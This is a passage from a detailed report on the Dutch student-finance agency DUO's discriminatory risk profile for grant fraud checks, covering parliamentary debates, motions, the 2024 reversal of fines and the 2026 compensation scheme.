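### Who misused the grant, and who was wrongly accused

Algorithm Audit attributed the 86.3% in the table largely to excessive checking of students with a non-European background. The figure does not mean that these students committed most of the misuse. If the 3.6% from the random sample held for all 248,650 grant holders in 2014, about 9,000 students were misusing the grant. DUO established misuse by 1,240 of the students in Algorithm Audit's data, so who got caught depended heavily on whom DUO checked.

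But that explanation is incomplete. Algorithm Audit's figures imply that DUO established misuse in about 60% of its visits to students with a non-European background and about 17% of its visits to everyone else. More visits alone would not produce a higher rate per visit. Misuse may have been more common among the students DUO picked who had a non-European background, or inspectors and DUO staff may have judged them more harshly. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and the random samples are too small to compare misuse by origin.

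Students with a non-European background were also three times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a visit that turned up no misuse. They accounted for 45.5% of such visits in 2014. (Algorithm Audit also gives this share as 40.5%, but only 45.5% fits its other totals.)

In the March debate Blaauw, an MP for the PVV, asked how many students DUO had wrongly found to be fraudsters. Dijkgraaf replied that DUO had reclaimed 10,617 grants in eleven years, and that 1,622 students had won their objection and another 587 had won on appeal. Those successful challenges equal about 21% of the reclaimed grants.

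This percentage does not measure wrongful accusations. Some students won for reasons unrelated to where they lived. The Central Appeals Tribunal ruled in 2016 that DUO could not use unauthorised inspectors, and students won earlier cases as a result. A student who had really lived at the address, meanwhile, might never have objected, or might have lost for lack of concrete evidence. Only a study of individual files could show how many were innocent, and PwC had not done one. Dijkgraaf gave this as the reason the investigations could not establish whether innocent students had been affected. Beckerman of the SP objected that successful court cases already proved that such students existed, and asked why Dijkgraaf did not apologise to them too.

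The Tweede Kamer record also contains the first results of the random checks that replaced the risk profile. DUO had checked 356 students and found that 244 lived at their registered address and 10 did not. It could not establish where 52 lived. Dijkgraaf did not account for the other 50, whose cases may still have been open. Among the 254 students with a clear result, the rate of misuse was 3.9%, close to the rates in the earlier samples. This suggests that misuse was uncommon among grant holders, but it does not show whether DUO was right about the students it accused under the old system.

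### Indirect, institutional or no discrimination

Ergin welcomed the apology but rejected the word "indirect". He asked what was indirect about officials discussing non-Dutch surnames in 2010, or about the bias noted in 2013, and called it "hard institutional discrimination". According to the Tweede Kamer record, Blaauw argued that the selection process was not discriminatory because origin had never been part of it. He added that if PwC could not guarantee equal treatment, it could not guarantee that there had been unequal treatment either.

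Blaauw had a point about PwC's cautious wording, which was based on data about neighbourhoods. Two months later, data on students' origin removed that uncertainty. His other argument fails because, under the legal definition, a rule can discriminate indirectly without mentioning origin and without anyone intending the effect.

Ergin's evidence shows that officials knew whom the profile selected, but not that they selected students because of their origin, which would be direct discrimination. A footnote in PwC's report supports him better. Some interviewees, when asked why DUO had kept searching among the "minority population", PwC's term for students in neighbourhoods with many migrants, said that this had a desirable deterrent effect. PwC found no document prescribing such a policy. If staff did target these students deliberately, "indirect" is too mild a word, but no investigation has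 tested whether they did. Discrimination can be both institutional and indirect, because "institutional" describes how an organisation's rules and habits produce it, while "indirect" is a legal category.

The remaining question is whether DUO's three criteria had an objective justification. To be justified, they must serve a legitimate aim and be suitable, necessary and proportionate. Preventing misuse of public money is a legitimate aim, and the Central Appeals Tribunal has allowed risk profiling for it, but the criteria must also meet the other three requirements.

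Using education to select students for checks disadvantaged those with a non-European background. Its suitability as a criterion is doubtful, because the evidence that it predicted misuse did not hold up in the second sample.

Age did not disadvantage these students, so it cannot count as indirect discrimination by origin. But Dijkgraaf's letter lists age itself as a protected characteristic, and the formula explicitly gave younger students more points. This is hard to reconcile with Algorithm Audit's statement that the profile made no direct distinction on any protected ground.

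Distance is the criterion with the strongest justification, since it had some predictive value for students in higher education. But from 2015 to 2023 DUO mostly checked mbo students, for whom Algorithm Audit found no such relation. DUO also used distance again in manual selection, which makes its use hard to defend as proportionate.

The Data Protection Authority ruled in November 2024 that DUO's processing of students' data had been discriminatory and therefore unlawful. Amnesty International concluded the same month that DUO had discriminated on grounds of race. Both went further than PwC, which had expressly declined to judge whether the checks were lawful.

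Students could not take a discrimination complaint about the checks to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Dijkgraaf took his definition of indirect discrimination from the General Equal Treatment Act, but Bamenga of D66 pointed out in the debate that this law does not cover unilateral government action such as risk profiling. For this reason, more than 800 complaints about government conduct fell outside the institute's remit in 2022. Dijkgraaf replied that the interior minister would study whether to extend the law.

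## How compensation came about, and what Van Baarle did after 2023

In June 2023 Dijkgraaf refused to discuss compensation before he had the findings. Once he had them, Ergin raised the issue on behalf of DENK. Ergin had requested the House's debate of 21 March 2024 and was the first to speak in it, while Van Baarle did not take part as a speaker.

### A scheme or the courts

Ergin asked whether Dijkgraaf would compensate students for their financial losses or make them go to court. He favoured a compensation scheme, partly for practical reasons. He argued that students would sue after the apology and had a considerable chance of winning damages because DUO had singled out their group. Both sides would then have to pay lawyers, so the minister might as well come up with a scheme first.

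Martens-America of the VVD asked whether DENK would also compensate students who had been checked but had lost nothing, such as a student whom inspectors visited because she was registered with relatives and found to be entitled to her grant. Ergin first said that the government should compensate people whom it had harmed financially. When Martens-America pressed him, he talked about what a court might award, according to the Tweede Kamer's record of the debate. This left her question open, and the government did not settle it until 2026.

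Dijkgraaf said he understood the question about compensation but wanted to talk to the students first. He was following a recent National Ombudsman report on redress schemes, which advised governments to start with the people affected and not to rush. Ergin asked why he couldn't talk to the students and work on compensation at the same time. Martens-America asked under what circumstances he would pay, but he declined to name any because he didn't want to prejudge the process. He promised the House a letter in the autumn. When Beckerman asked for a reporting point, as Van Baarle had in 2023, he replied that students could already contact DUO through its website.

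### The votes of 26 March 2024

In motion 222, Ergin and Beckerman asked the government to investigate how it could financially compensate students harmed by DUO's approach to fraud. Dijkgraaf advised against the motion. Before the vote, Ergin reduced it to a request not to rule out compensation in advance. The revised motion was numbered 235, the same number as Van der Laan's 2023 motion in a different file. The House rejected the revised motion, although it added little to what Dijkgraaf had already said in the debate.

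The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Fraudebestrijding door DUO* (2024) lists the SP, GroenLinks-PvdA, PvdD, DENK, Volt, D66, ChristenUnie and FVD as supporters. In the same round of votes, the House adopted a VVD motion that was worded very similarly but addressed a different subject. It asked the government not to rule out risk-based checks in advance, and DENK voted against it.

Ergin had more success with motion 223, which asked for personal letters of apology to all students who had suffered indirect discrimination. Dijkgraaf accepted it on condition that he could send the letters to students DUO had checked, without having to work out which of them it had discriminated against. NSC, the CDA and the SGP, which had opposed the compensation motion, voted for the letters, and the House adopted the motion. It also adopted three other motions by Ergin, on screening DUO's other processes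 for discrimination, reviewing the student finance law for harshness, and letting students object online.

In April about 5,000 current and former students, roughly a fifth of those DUO had selected for a visit under the old system, received a letter inviting them to talk to the ministry and DUO. Of these, 83 came to one of eleven meetings. Afterwards DUO began revising its guidelines for home visits.

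### Why the government decided to repay everyone

A new cabinet took office in July 2024, with Eppo Bruins as education minister. In his letter of 11 November 2024, he announced that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment demand it had imposed between 2012 and June 2023 on students selected under the old system. All four parties in his coalition (PVV, VVD, NSC and BBB) had voted against Ergin's compensation motion eight months earlier.

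The reason was that DUO's decisions would not hold up in court. Bruins accepted that the selection had discriminated indirectly and without justification, which breached a fundamental right. Based on rulings by the Central Appeals Tribunal, he expected judges to exclude what inspectors had found in students' homes or learned from neighbours after such a selection. DUO had no other evidence, and nobody could establish years later where a student had been living.

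The district court of Overijssel had reasoned similarly on 29 October, when it overturned DUO's decision in one student's case. About 80 other cases were pending. Most students had never challenged DUO's decision or had already lost, and such decisions are normally final. But DUO must reconsider a closed case if the student brings new facts, and Bruins thought the discrimination counted as a new fact because only the investigations by PwC and Algorithm Audit had revealed it. By then 23 students had asked DUO to reopen their cases.

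So he could wait for the courts to overturn the decisions or reverse them all himself, and he chose the second, partly because it would be cheaper. He also stressed that this case was specific because the government had ignored earlier warnings, nobody had validated the selection, and the consequences were the same in every file. He was not promising to repay everyone a faulty risk profile had ever selected.

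The debate on harm had been held up since 2023 because nobody knew which students DUO had wrongly accused. Under this reasoning, the evidence was unusable in every case, so there was no need to identify them. This meant that students who had deliberately misused the grant would also get their money back. Bruins called this socially undesirable but saw no legal way to avoid it.

Ergin's influence on the decision is hard to establish. On 23 October Bruins promised him in committee that the letter would include the findings on manual selection. A decision note of 6 November by Ministerie van OCW (2024) confirms that officials had added these findings, and Bruins gave the faulty manual selection as one of his reasons for repaying students. But two earlier notes attached to the decision note, dated 12 and 25 September, deal with what to do for the students, so the ministry was already weighing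 its options before Bruins made his promise to Ergin and before the court in Overijssel ruled.

### Who gets money back

Bruins expected the reversal to affect about 10,000 students. They get back what they repaid and any fine. DUO had usually moved them to the lower grant as well, and they receive the living-away grant they missed as a result only if they stayed registered at the address where DUO had checked them.

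He put the cost at just over €47 million, plus a provisional €14 million to carry it out. By mid-2023 DUO had reclaimed and fined €20.6 million in total, so much of the difference is probably grant money that students did not receive after the check.

The 2024 decision left out students whom inspectors had visited without any financial consequence, students checked in the pilots before 2012, and students whom DUO has selected by random sample since June 2023. It also did not cover damages, such as for psychological harm or debts a student ran up because of a fine.

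In February 2025, Bruins informed the House that he would begin payments before it had adopted the education budget, starting with requests that had long been waiting at DUO. He estimated that this would cost €200,000 before the budget passed. DUO started on the other reversals in September 2025, ten months after the decision.

### Damages, from 2026

DUO had meanwhile begun to receive claims for damages. In a letter of 2 April 2026, education minister Rianne Letschert accepted that the state was liable for the harm caused by the decisions. They had breached the ban on discrimination and European privacy law, and the home visits had violated students' right to privacy. She proposed a standard payment for each group:

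| Group | Students | Standard offer | Can choose an individual assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home visit in 2012–2023, no fine or reclaim | about 12,000 | €500 | No |
| Home visit in 2012–2023, with a fine or reclaim | about 10,000 | €2,000 plus statutory interest | Yes |
| Home visit in the pilots of 2009–2012 | at most 4,000 | As above, depending on whether there was a fine or reclaim | As above |

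DUO will approach the first two groups itself. It has no accurate list of the pilot students, so they must come forward. They can also ask DUO to reverse its original decision.

In 2024, Martens-America asked whether students whom inspectors had visited and cleared would get money. They receive €500 as compensation for non-material harm. The government assumes that these students suffered no further damage, so it offers them no individual assessment.

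Suppose DUO reclaimed €2,000 from Sam, the invented mbo student who lives with an aunt, and imposed a €1,000 fine. Sam paid both, then stayed registered at the aunt's address for ten more months on the lower grant. The two grants differ by about €165 a month at the September 2023 rates for higher education, used here for simplicity.

- Reclaimed grant: €2,000
- Fine: €1,000
- Missed grant: 10 × €165 = €1,650
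- Standard damages: €2,000

The total is €6,650, plus interest. If Sam had changed registration straight after the check, the missed grant would not be included and the total would be €5,000. A student whom inspectors had visited and cleared would get €500.

Anyone who accepts the standard offer signs a settlement and gives up further claims for damages. Sam could instead ask for an individual assessment, but would have to prove the damage, would lose the standard offer for good, and could end up with less than €2,000. Letschert expected the standard offer to be enough for the great majority. Because the choice is risky and final, the government will pay for independent legal help and has set aside €4 million for it.

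She estimated the total cost at €80 million, about half of it for administration. If every student in the first two groups accepted, the standard payments would total about €26 million before interest. That would leave roughly €14 million for interest, pilot students and larger individual awards.

DUO will handle the claims itself, although some students asked whether it could judge them objectively. Letschert argued that DUO could combine damages with the repayments, so that students would get clarity on both at once. This is efficient, but students who want more than the standard amount must prove their harm to the agency that caused it, which makes the legal help more important for them.

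Letschert planned to start paying damages after the summer of 2026, beginning with students who had been fined or had to repay money. Students who had only received a visit would follow from the end of 2026, once the software was ready. She expected DUO to finish the reversals in 2028 and the last individual assessments in 2030, 18 years after the first of these fines. Her letter did not include the number of students repaid so far.

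### Ergin's motions of 2025 and 2026

Ergin had asked for that number a year earlier. His motion 1193 of 22 May 2025 requested a report, before the next budget debate, on how many students the government had compensated, what was causing delays and whether there was enough money. Bruins left the motion to the judgement of the House and promised an update before the summer, according to Tweede Kamer's *DUO en hoger onderwijs*. The House adopted the motion on 27 May. Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties DUO en hoger onderwijs* (2025) shows that the VVD, BBB, PVV and JA21 voted against. The motion's preamble stated that DUO had harmed "tens of thousands" of students financially, but the government's figure for fines and reclaims is about 10,000.

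The House's education committee discussed the damages scheme with Letschert on 8 April 2026, and Ergin attended for DENK. The agenda, in Tweede Kamer's *Hoger onderwijs, studiefinanciering en DUO* (2026), also included an update on another of his motions, which asked the ministry to repeat its search for tainted data and origin-related indicators. The first search had missed DUO's risk profile.

In the plenary follow-up on 16 April, Ergin tabled two motions on DUO. In number 1247, Ergin asked the government to give students all the documents on their case, and stated that 25,000 students were eligible for compensation. Letschert had used almost the same figure for students selected for a home visit between 2012 and 2023. Her first two groups add up to about 22,000, and the pilots could bring the total to 26,000, so 25,000 is a fair approximation, though not a count of who will be paid.

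Letschert called this motion superfluous because students could already ask DUO for their files. Ergin replied that an ordinary request only produces what an agency considers relevant, while a student in court is entitled to every document relating to the case. He said the recovery operation for the childcare benefits scandal had shown that the government does not always apply that definition consistently. Letschert stood by her advice but offered to talk again if students ran into obstacles, according to the Tweede Kamer's plenary record. This difference matters to students who choose an individual assessment, because they have to supply the proof.

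In his other motion, number 1248, he asked for DUO's new checks to be tested externally for proportionality, bias and discrimination before DUO starts using them. Letschert was willing to have the entire process tested and left the decision on the motion to the House.

JA21 wanted to narrow the scheme. Boomsma (2026), in *Motie van het lid Boomsma*, asked the government to offer damages proactively only to people wrongly labelled as fraudsters, arguing that it was unjust to reward fraud. The government had conceded that some cheats would be paid. But applying Boomsma's condition would require identifying who had cheated, and the only evidence for that is what DUO obtained unlawfully. Letschert advised against the motion for much the same reason, and added that the checks had violated the privacy of those who cheated too. A student's past conduct could still count in an individual assessment.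 The House scheduled the votes on these three motions for 21 April 2026.

### Van Baarle's motions on fraud control and risk models

Van Baarle worked on the wider problem in these years. His two main motions on it do not mention DUO. Both followed from a parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy and public services, which examined the background to the childcare benefits scandal.

In a motion on 25 April 2024, Van Baarle asked the House to endorse the inquiry's conclusion that the government had violated the right to equal treatment in fighting fraud. He also asked the cabinet to set out what further measures it would take to prevent this. He cited the unnecessary use of data on nationality and dual nationality as evidence. DUO's profile had used neither, so measures aimed only at such data would not have covered it.

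His next motion is much more relevant to the DUO case. The inquiry had been unable to find out how certain risk models came about. On 15 January 2025 Van Baarle and colleagues therefore asked the government to make it policy to document the decision and reasoning behind each risk model it creates, why each indicator is included, and what safeguards apply. The House adopted the motion on 21 January, with only the PVV and JA21 against, according to Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Rapport parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening* (2025). The House also adopted his motion against setting targets for fraud control in social security, but rejected one to secure funding for a bill that would strengthen citizens' protection in administrative law.

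If this policy had existed in 2010, DUO would have had to explain in writing why an mbo 2 student's score should be multiplied by 1.2 and a university student's by 0.8, why living near one's parents pointed to misuse, and what would protect students if it didn't. PwC could then have examined that file instead of relying so heavily on interviews about decisions made more than a decade earlier.

But documentation alone might not have stopped the profile. The motion does not require anyone to test the reasons or check the results later, so DUO could have complied by writing "experience of investigators" beside each indicator. The motion also sets no period for keeping the documents, so they could be lost, as some of DUO's early analyses were. It is unclear whether "risk model" would cover the instructions for manual selection, where most of the bias arose.
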